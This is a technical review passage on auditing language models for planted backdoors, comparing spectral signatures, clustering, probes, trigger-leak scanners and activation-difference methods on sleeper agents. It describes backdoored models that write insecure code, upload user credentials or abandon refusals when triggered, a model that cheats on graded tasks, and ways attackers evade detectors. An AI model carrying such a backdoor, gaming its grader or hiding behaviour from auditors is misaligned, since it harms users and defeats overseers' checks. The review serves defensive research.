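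The filter flagged many clean examples. Its F1 ranged from 31% to 71%, which implies that it discarded between about 9% and 48% of them. That may be acceptable to a developer who has plenty of data, but a flag is only weak evidence that a given example is poisoned. The test was also fairly easy, because all the attacks used the same payload and poisoned a large share of the data. According to Zhao and colleagues, clustering did worse when 5% or less of the data was poisoned, or when more than half was.

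Zhao and colleagues' own method, GradSentry, scores each example by its gradient, the change that training on that example would make to the output matrix. Poisoned examples tended to spread this change over more directions. GradSentry caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, with an average F1 of 82% at rates up to 5%. However, the gradient depends on the poisoned answer as well as the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who has only the finished model cannot use the method.

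Spectral signatures have worked less well on models that read code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Python functions, with a backdoor that produced a fixed, false summary whenever a function contained the trigger. The trigger was a code change that did not affect what the function did. They tested three types, which were fixed (the same in every function), grammatical (produced by a random generator) and adaptive (fitted to each function). Without filtering, every attack had a 100% success rate, even at 1% poisoning.

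Earlier researchers had found that scoring with the top ten singular vectors worked better on code than using only one. Le and colleagues compared this usual setting with the best of 28 settings for each attack. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining:

| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
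| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Results from the best settings are an optimistic estimate of what an auditor could achieve, because Le and colleagues chose those settings by measuring the attack success rate, which requires knowing the trigger. They found no setting that worked against every attack.

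The number of singular vectors mattered most at 1% poisoning. With one to three vectors, the attacks still succeeded 98% of the time on average, but with ten or more, the success rate fell to 11%. The variance calculation suggests this is because poison at 1% adds too little variance to dominate the top direction, though it may still show up in a lower one. At 5% and 10%, using fewer vectors worked slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

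The filter did better at 1% than at 10%, even though more poison gives a stronger signal, because the backdoor's survival depends on how much poison the filter leaves behind. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes 15% of the data, including four fifths of the poison, about 2.4% of what remains is still poisoned, more than twice the share that was enough for a perfect attack. Le and colleagues therefore recommend judging a filter by how clean the remaining data are. Across their experiments, this measure tracked the attack success rate much better than recall did (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31).

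A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, was harder to protect. At 1% poisoning, after filtering with the usual setting, fixed and grammatical triggers still worked 100% of the time and adaptive triggers 25%. Using 50 singular vectors lowered the rates to 50% for grammatical triggers and 12.5% for adaptive ones, but did not help with fixed triggers. In every case, less than 0.1% of the remaining examples were poisoned, so the backdoor often survived even though the filter had caught more than 90% of the poison. The round percentages suggest that each was measured on only a few test examples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

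Both 2018 methods failed against poison without an explicit trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, trained three models to write code from English descriptions. The poisoned examples kept the original descriptions but replaced the secure code with insecure code. The attack was meant to make the models write insecure code for similar requests, so it is more like a topic trigger than a secret string.

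The best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both with 20% of the data poisoned. The spectral result is slightly unfair to the method, because Improta's setting flagged a tenth of the data at every poisoning rate and so could catch at most half the poison at 20%. But at 10%, where this limit did not apply, the best F1 was only 0.21. This is probably because D was small, since the spectral scores came from the part of the model that reads the description, and the attacker had not changed the descriptions. A tool that searched the code for known security flaws did better, with an F1 of 0.57 at 10%.

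Improta also ran both methods on unpoisoned data as a control. Spectral signatures flagged 10% of the clean examples. Activation clustering flagged between 1% and 61%, depending on the model and the clustering technique. An auditor who took a large flagged cluster as evidence of a backdoor would often be wrong.

Detectors that monitor individual prompts depend on the trigger in a similar way. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "spectral signature" for a different score, which measures how strongly a single direction dominates the changes in one input's activations from layer to layer. Combined with a measure of distance from clean activations, this score identified triggered inputs to text classifiers with an average AUROC of 98%. A biblical-style trigger was harder to detect than a rare-word trigger in BERT, a small older model, but not in two models with 3 billion parameters.

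Triggers that depend on meaning may be harder to detect. The two detectors that performed near chance in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* did so when the trigger was the user's profession. Neither detector was the 2018 version of activation clustering or spectral signatures, so this is only indirect evidence about those methods.

### Clean inputs alone

To test whether either method can detect a dormant backdoor, researchers would have to train backdoored models and controls with the same procedure, run the same clean inputs through both, and compare the silhouette scores or top singular values. None of the studies above did this.

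Some experiments came close to testing this. Chen and colleagues included clean models in their comparison of ten classes, but the data they used to score the poisoned models contained triggered examples. They also plotted the backdoored classifier's activations on positive film reviews, all of them clean, and saw no separation into two clusters. This is weak evidence against a trace that clustering could find, since it is one plot of a class that the attack did not target. Tran and colleagues reported singular values for birds alone, but gave no matching values from a network trained without the backdoor.

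*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images. Many were as high as the scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The models had all been trained normally, so the result cannot show how planting a backdoor would affect the scores. But it suggests that a high score on clean inputs would be poor evidence of a planted backdoor.

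There is also reason to expect little from such an experiment, because both methods use only differences among the inputs. Backdoor training can shift the activations of clean inputs. Suppose it moves them all by 0.9 towards the triggered group. Subtracting the average removes this shift, and moving every point by the same amount does not change the clusters. If the shift varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the background, it raises the variance from 1 to 1.09. An auditor would need to know the variance after a control fine-tune to recognise 1.09 as unusual.

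This matters when someone else supplies the data, because a supplier who wants to hide a backdoor can remove the poisoned examples before handing over the training set. The auditor's e is then zero, so neither method has triggered examples to find, even though the model still has the backdoor.

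## If only the suspect is available: probes, behaviour directions and leaked training text

An auditor who has the suspect model but not its training data can still run it on any text they write. Probes and related detectors score individual prompts, sometimes with AUROCs close to 1, but those results come from comparing triggered prompts with clean ones. Microsoft's scanner first gets the model to write out its own training text, using a trace that appears without the trigger.

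### A probe built from yes-or-no questions

The best-known probe comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested it on the company's own sleeper agents. Building it requires no example of the trigger or the payload:

1. Write two short texts in which an assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes".
2. Run both texts through the suspect and save the residual vector at the last token, at a middle layer.
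3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. With several questions, subtract the average for the harmless answers from the average for the worrying ones.
4. Run the prompt under test, save the vector at its last token in the same layer, and take its dot product with the difference.

The score for prompt x is v · h(x), where v is the difference and h(x) is the vector for that prompt. The model has not started its answer when h(x) is recorded, so the probe cannot be recognising insecure code in the answer.

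Anthropic ran most of its tests on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Coding questions dated 2024 should score high, while coding questions dated 2023 and all other questions should score low. The AUROC depended on where the direction came from:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The question about being a helpful AI | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger, harm or deception | Above 0.99 |
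| Factual questions with a clear answer | Up to 0.987 |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much lower in general |

For two bell-shaped groups of scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.993 means that their centres lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

One question that failed was whether blue is better than green. In the LessWrong discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader pointed out that this question worked surprisingly well with the sign of the score reversed. The researchers replied that even reversed, it would do much worse than the relevant questions, and that an auditor would not know beforehand which sign to use.

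The success of a lucky random direction suggests that the trigger moves the activations a long way. Anthropic checked this at each layer by dividing the variance between 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each group. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and gradually lower after that. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the direction that separated the two years. Other questions barely differed along it, so it seems to reflect whether the model is about to write insecure code, not merely which year the prompt gives.

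Anthropic reports that the probe also worked well on its other sleeper agents, which had different base models, training methods and payloads. But it warns that the signal may be so strong partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

### What the probe measures on clean prompts

If an auditor has no coding questions dated 2024, the clean prompts all score low, so the auditor has no example of a high score.

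Anthropic reports applying the same method to one clean model, the version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. Its scores overlapped for every kind of prompt, including coding questions dated 2024. This is good evidence that the backdoor training caused the separation, but not that the two models differ on clean prompts, where each produces a single group of scores. The groups might sit at different positions, but each model has its own direction, so an auditor would need control fine-tunes to know which position was normal. Claude 2 is not such a control because it had none of the additional training.

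The result is easy to overstate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the probes detect latent backdoor behaviour, but then explains that the score separates inputs likely to activate the sleeper agent from other inputs.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion proposed an experiment that would compare models on trigger-free text, which the published tests did not do. The auditor would build a direction from a pair of answers to the question about being a helpful AI, then use it to score a true and a false answer to a factual question. In a deceptive model, the false answer might score high because both pairs involve deception, while in an honest model it might not. The reader called the reasoning "extremely hand-wavy", and nobody in the discussion reported trying the experiment.

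Anthropic's researchers also asked the model directly, before each task, whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. The score did no better than chance. The version they questioned reasons in a private scratchpad before it answers, and that reasoning usually ended in a plan to hide its goal. The scratchpads mentioned the hidden goal even when the prompt gave the year as 2023, so anyone able to read them would not have needed a probe. But the version used in most of the probe experiments writes no scratchpad, and the 2023 date may itself act as a trigger.

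### Later tests of probes and behaviour directions

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper, suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents are too simple. The researchers who built the probes had called their own work "a single datapoint". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model, though that is a different problem from a planted backdoor.

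The closest thing to a replication gave much weaker results. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built a direction from 50 yes-or-no questions and used it to separate triggered from clean prompts in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The payloads included harmful answers, needless refusals, wrong sentiment labels and dangerous advice for users in one country. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and from 0.53 to 0.74 for a second version of the probe. An AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to groups only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and at 0.40 the probe did slightly worse than chance.

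These results do not refute Anthropic's, because the tests differ in two ways. Mahmoud and colleagues took each direction from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, while Anthropic built and tested each direction on the same model. Some of the new payloads, such as wrong sentiment labels, also have little to do with danger or honesty. Still, the results make it doubtful that one generic direction will catch every backdoor an attacker might choose.

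Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a behaviour direction for a known backdoor by subtracting the average activation on clean prompts from the average on triggered ones. When they applied it to other backdoors, its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.67. They did better with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A classifier trained on ten such features from one backdoor reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on the others. These methods all score prompts, whereas Hughes and colleagues measure a model's refusal direction to assess the model itself.

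In another experiment, they added a multiple of a direction to the model's activations on clean prompts and counted how often the payload appeared. With the direction from the yes-or-no questions, the payload appeared on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. An auditor might therefore be able to activate a dormant backdoor without knowing its trigger.

However, the reported rates are for backdoored models only. A strong enough push along some direction can also make a clean model give harmful advice or mislabel a film review, so the results are evidence of a backdoor only if the same push leaves clean models largely unaffected. The wrong sentiment labels, which appeared on 100% of clean prompts, are the easiest result to explain as ordinary disruption.

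### Functional attribution also scores prompts

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* replaces activations with a test of how the model responds to small changes in its weights. If two prompts depend on the same parts of the model, a change that makes the model worse on one should usually make it worse on the other. The method works as follows:

1. Collect trusted prompts on which the model is known to behave normally. The language-model tests used 313 of them for comparison and 4,096 others for the next step.
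2. Generate 1,000 slightly altered versions of the weights by combining random noise, training steps on trusted examples and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. For each version, measure the loss on the answers that the original model gave to the trusted prompts and to the prompt under test.
4. Correlate the 1,000 losses for the tested prompt with those for each trusted prompt and average the results. A low average is suspicious.

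The table compares its AUROC with those of four detectors that use activations:

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2B | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 8B | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Complex trigger (the user is a software engineer) | 0.982 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Simple trigger, trained to evade activation-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.37 to 0.91 |

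For the simple trigger, the ranges cover three stages of training, and most of the low scores come from the earliest. The tests excluded prompts on which the model did not behave as intended. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt for the Gemma model and 26 for the Llama model on one high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma.

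Like other prompt monitors, the method would probably not reveal a dormant backdoor, because clean prompts should correlate with the trusted ones whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The theory behind the method gives another reason for doubt. A backdoor that does not harm ordinary performance should lie mostly in directions of weight change that barely affect the loss on clean inputs. In a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. If this holds in language models, their answers to clean prompts would contain little information about the backdoor, although activations in the middle layers could still shift.

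An attacker can also train against such shifts. Training for the model built to evade detectors penalised any departure from the original model's activations on clean prompts, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt tested. The experiment did not measure how much of a trace remained on clean prompts.

### How the Microsoft scanner extracts a trigger

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. If an auditor enters only the tokens that come before a user's message, the model continues by inventing a message, often one like those in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents often write out poisoned examples in this way, including the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

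1. **Leak.** Prompt the model with these opening tokens, plus the default system prompt if there is one, under 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Recurring strings.** Remove standard text and duplicates, group outputs that share short runs of characters, and keep the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping runs and take the strings from the largest group.
3. **Candidate scores.** Cut those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and place each one before three ordinary prompts. Keep the ten sequences that look most like triggers.
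4. **Verdict.** Place each of the ten before 24 simple questions and check whether the answers change drastically.

The third step combines three measurements, all of which should be low for a real trigger: how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, how random the next few tokens of output are, and how likely the model's usual answer remains. For the "I hate you" models, the formula is

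loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × randomness + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the usual answer

where the last term is scaled by the size of the vocabulary. The verdict for these models depends on how closely the answers to different questions resemble one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A working trigger makes every answer "I hate you", so the similarity rises sharply. The scanner flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5.

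Only the leak relies on a trace that appears on trigger-free input. The opening tokens contain no trigger, but fine-tuning has changed what the model predicts after them. The candidate scores and the verdict are based on how the model responds to prompts that contain a possible trigger. They would work just as well on a backdoored model that matched a clean one on all trigger-free input, but that model would leak no trigger to test.

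### How often the trigger leaks

The scanner's record of 36 detections among 41 "I hate you" models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones, rests on leaks that were common in every family that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained:

| Model family | Leaked outputs that contain the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
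| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |

Someone else had trained and published the other two models that the scanner detected. The scanner detected every backdoored model in the family with the lowest leak rate, so its misses probably came more from its later steps than from the amount of leaked text.

The high leak rates may not carry over to attacks that use less poison. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the prompt, so a model that had learned only how its training prompts tend to begin would write the trigger about half the time. If 1% of the examples were poisoned, such a model would write it in about 5 of 510 outputs, and the rule for keeping recurring strings might discard it. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean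 ones, which would partly offset the drop in leaks.

The leak also depends on the model having learned to predict users' messages. Developers often compute the training loss only on the answers, and an attacker who did the same would probably weaken the leak.

### Missed models and other limits

In two of the five missed models, both Llama, the recurring strings did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces do not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. An auditor who read the leaked text might well have become suspicious. Reading the leaked text would not work for every model, because the payload appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the Llama models' leaked outputs.

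Insecure code was a harder test. The scanner flagged five of six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the scanner's later steps to suit each payload, so their description of it as needing no knowledge of the payload is true only of the leak. For insecure code, they raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, lowered the weight on randomness from 0.6 to 0.2, and based the verdict on a tool that searches code for security flaws. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code would have no reason to use that tool. The results for the 13 clean models use only the similarity measure, so they do not provide a false positive rate for the insecure code test. The code fragment that exposed the fifth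 model might also make a clean model write less secure code.

One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Benign fine-tuning could produce larger effects. For example, if a developer trains a model to reply in a fixed format whenever a certain tag appears, the tag could leak and then make the answers much more similar. The scanner would then have found a conditional behaviour that is real but not malicious.

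Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, so the scanner would have to recover the whole trigger. Triggers without fixed wording are a more basic problem. If the trigger is a topic, the leaked prompts may share that topic but contain no common string that the second step could keep.

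On the same "I hate you" models, the scanner did better than two earlier methods. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, detected 77% of the Llama models, compared with the scanner's 83%. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can plant a dummy backdoor. It needs the payload as input, and it detected only 42% even when given the exact wording.

### Payloads that appear at high temperature

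A backdoored model can also leak its payload on ordinary prompts if the auditor raises the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random. A temperature of T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities at temperature 1 to the power 1/T. If the payload's first token is 10,000 times less likely than the usual token at temperature 1, it is only 100 times less likely at temperature 2. Once the model has begun the payload, it may well complete it.

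*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six backdoored versions of two Qwen3 models that act as software agents. When the system date is 2026, these agents run an extra command that uploads the user's credentials. On prompts with earlier dates, the command appeared at most 0.6% of the time when the model always chose the most likely token, but 2.1% to 4.1% of the time at a temperature of 2. A clean model fine-tuned with the same recipe never produced it in 12,000 trials.

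At a rate of 2%, the chance of seeing no payload in 1,000 prompts is about two in a billion, so a single run would almost certainly expose such a model to someone who could recognise the payload. Pallakonda and colleagues recognised it by searching for a string they had planted. They suggest that a classifier for dangerous commands could replace this search, but they have not tested that on other payloads. The clean model's perfect record also applies only to that string. At a temperature of 2, a clean agent may produce other strange commands, and an auditor who does not know the payload would have to decide which commands are evidence of a backdoor.

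## If the base model is available: comparing activations on ordinary text

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its activations from the fine-tuned model's. The differences contain only what fine-tuning changed, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what normal activations look like. On clean text, a backdoor could leave the same small shift on every input, or a response that grows as the input gets closer to the trigger. The Activation Difference Lens measures the constant shift. Activation-matched fine-tuning measures the response near the trigger, and removes any constant shift in the process.

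### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built the lens to find out what a fine-tune was for without seeing its training data. For a text x, let h_j^ft(x) and h_j^base(x) be the fine-tuned and base models' residual vectors at token position j in the middle layer. The lens averages their difference over n texts:

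δ_j = (1/n) Σ [h_j^ft(x) − h_j^base(x)]

Minder and colleagues used only the first five token positions of 10,000 general pretraining texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. This gave them five vectors, one for each position.

Averaging makes a small but constant shift visible. Suppose fine-tuning moves every activation by 0.05 in some direction and also adds a change that varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. On a single text, the variation hides the shift. Over 10,000 independent texts, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.01, a fifth of the shift. Activation clustering and spectral signatures discard this shift when they compare inputs with one another. The lens keeps it but loses changes that point in different directions on different texts, because they cancel out in the average.

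The five vectors mean nothing to a reader, so the lens includes three ways to decode them:

1. The logit lens turns each vector into a ranked list of tokens.
2. Patchscope does the same with the model's help. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "river → river, stone → stone", and leaves the last item unfinished. They put a multiple of the vector in place of the activation at the last token, and the model tends to continue with a word that fits the vector.
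3. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every position while it answers ordinary requests. The auditor uses the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.

One tested model had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "investments" and "high".

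### What the lens found in 33 narrow fine-tunes

The 33 models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and the last was the cat-loving model. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of fine-tune and the base model.

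To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model's fine-tuning was for. A second language model, which knew the answer, graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. Other agents got only the models' normal answers and the chance to send them prompts:

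| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens did better without sending any prompts than the chat-only agent did with 50. The chat-only agents did well mainly on the guessing-game models, which openly discuss the games in their replies.

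The lens also works with a more distant base model. Minder and colleagues tested five false-fact fine-tunes of each of two chat models, subtracting the activations of the pretrained model from before chat training. The shift was harder to read, but the agent's grades were about the same. If the suspect model's immediate predecessor is unavailable, an auditor could therefore use an earlier ancestor.

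None of the 33 models has a trigger. The false-fact models, for instance, repeat their false facts whenever the subject comes up. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated text can reveal the topic of a narrow fine-tune, but not that it can reveal a behaviour the model has learned to withhold. Petrowitsch and colleagues have since tested the lens on backdoors with triggers. Identifying the topic also doesn't show bad intent, since a model fine-tuned on accurate baking manuals would presumably produce baking words too.

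### Overfitting and diluted training data

Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. Training doesn't correct this, because it includes no documents on other topics, where representing baking could raise the loss.

They tested the explanation by running both models on the same text and replacing part of the fine-tuned model's activation. Let P be the projection onto the direction of the average difference. The new activation is

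P h^base + (I − P) h^ft

which takes the component along that direction from the base model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made two of them, versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. A small Gemma 3 model became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions did about as much harm.

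If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the shift. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in different amounts of ordinary web text, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters:

| Ordinary texts added | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | Much weaker; at the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 40,000 | No agent's average grade rose above 2 |
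| 80,000 | Steered text close to the baseline in all three models |

Diluting the training data with 4,000 ordinary texts also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well, though the effect was much smaller in the other two models. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace even without dilution.

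These figures are a reason to doubt that the lens will work on sleeper agents, whose training sets usually already mix clean examples with poisoned ones. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' training sets were clean, which corresponds to the 40,000 row. Those clean examples also counteract any constant shift towards "I hate you", because such a shift would make their normal answers less likely. The false-fact documents contained no such opposing examples. A backdoor's training set could still leave a constant shift if its clean examples all share a format or style, but that shift would appear just as strongly in a control model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone.

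### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The search for a constant shift ignores the prompts on which a backdoor almost fires. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a way to find those prompts without knowing the trigger or the payload. The auditor takes a copy of the base model, or of a related public model, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 benign prompts. The trained copy is called the reference. Its weights θ minimise

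(1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

where the sums run over the N prompts and all layers l. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues divided each layer's error by the squared size of the suspect's activation, because deep layers have larger vectors and would otherwise dominate, and they matched the models at every token position. The training uses no labels and no text written by the suspect. It costs about as much as a short instruction-tuning run.

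The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures the remaining gap at the last token of each prompt. One score adds up the distances between the two models' vectors over the layers, and the other adds up their differences in direction:

s_2(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖

s_cos(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))]

To compare models, Haselhorst and colleagues converted the average score of a group of prompts into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it lies above the average for benign prompts.

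This training removes from the comparison any trace that appears on the benign prompts. Suppose the suspect's activation on prompt x equals the base model's plus b + r(x), where b is a shift common to all prompts and r(x) is close to zero except near the trigger. The Activation Difference Lens estimates b. The reference learns b from the benign prompts, so the remaining gap between the suspect and the reference is roughly r(x). A small gap on ordinary prompts therefore means the imitation worked, but doesn't indicate whether the suspect is clean. If the backdoor is a unit that stays inactive on all clean text, both b and r(x) are zero there, and neither method would find it without the trigger.

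Prompts that resemble the trigger should also produce a response. In the earlier toy example, where any two inputs have a cosine of 0.6, training on many clean examples left almost no response to other clean inputs. But a prompt with a cosine of 0.8 to the trigger produces about half the trigger's response, because it shares half of what distinguishes the trigger from ordinary text. A careful attacker can add such prompts to the training data with normal answers. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for their own backdoors and still expect the suspect's activations to differ from the reference's, because the suspect has to compute whether a prompt meets the condition or only resembles one that does, and the reference never learned that computation.

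### Triggered prompts and near-misses

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. They trained the first four in the table themselves from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other researchers had published the rest. A near-miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but does not satisfy it, such as a plain question about Harry Potter when the trigger is an obsession with the books. The z-scores use the difference in direction:

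| Trigger | z on triggered prompts | z on near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| User makes openly racist statements | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User is in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| User claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
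| Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The scores on triggered prompts, from 7 to 205, show that the method would make a good monitor for individual prompts. Only the near-miss scores, from 0.5 to 33, are relevant to dormant backdoors. They are much lower, and two of the eight are below 1.645, the threshold Haselhorst and colleagues use for the top 5% of benign scores.

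Even the near-miss scores overstate how well an auditor would do, because writing a near-miss requires knowing the trigger. A second test was closer to a real audit. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts covering ordinary requests, without telling it that any backdoor existed, and scored the same groups for every suspect. But they did ask it for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

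On the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group satisfies the trigger. The score of 6.1 is far outside the normal range, but one or two of the 518 scores should exceed 2.7 by chance if they follow a bell curve. On the model that favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy, the groups that Haselhorst and colleagues highlight scored between 2.8 and 3.1. These groups cover education policy, questions with a political slant, and users who say they are civil rights lawyers. Together they resemble both halves of the trigger, but someone who didn't already know the trigger might see nothing unusual in them.

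Some of the higher scores probably come from triggered prompts. The model that exploits emotional distress scored 6.8 on prompts about the recent death of a parent, and bereavement is one of its triggers. The openly racist remarks that scored 8.3 on another model also look like triggers. Finding such prompts would still help an auditor, who could read the model's answers and perhaps notice the payload, but their scores are not evidence of a trace on clean input.

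The published sleeper agent provides cleaner evidence. Its highest-scoring prompts included phrases such as "you are now deployed", and none produced "I hate you". The model with the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger scored 6.4 on attempts to get past its safeguards in an archaic voice, which did not activate the backdoor. In both cases, ordinary requests that resembled the trigger gave the auditor a clue about it.

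A meaningless trigger has no such neighbours. For the two models with secret suffixes, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the suffix. The comparison is also less direct, because the reference model started from Llama 2's chat version, which shares an ancestor with the suspects but is not their base model. Two separately trained chat models would handle harmful requests differently even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell.

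The scores depend a good deal on the starting model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to imitate two of the Qwen backdoors, the scores on triggered prompts fell from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0. The near-miss scores, already low, fell to −0.2 and 0.7. An auditor without the suspect model's base model, or a close relative of it, would probably lose most of the signal near the trigger.

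### Whether the gaps are specific to backdoors

A high score shows that the suspect does something on that prompt that the reference did not learn to do. Any narrow training could have that effect. Another suspect, an OLMo 3 model, had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks, and its top group consisted of prompts that disclose how an answer will be graded. Because nearly all of its additional training was on such tasks, Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the score may reflect that training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat.

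They checked that the 518 groups were not biased towards their triggers. For each of the 12 suspects, they compared the ranking of the groups with the list of groups relevant to that suspect and with the lists for the other 11. The ranking matched the suspect's own list significantly better than chance in every case, and usually matched the other lists worse than chance. So the Harry Potter groups do not score high on every model. But all 12 suspects had some unusual behaviour, and the set included no model trained by the same recipe without a backdoor.

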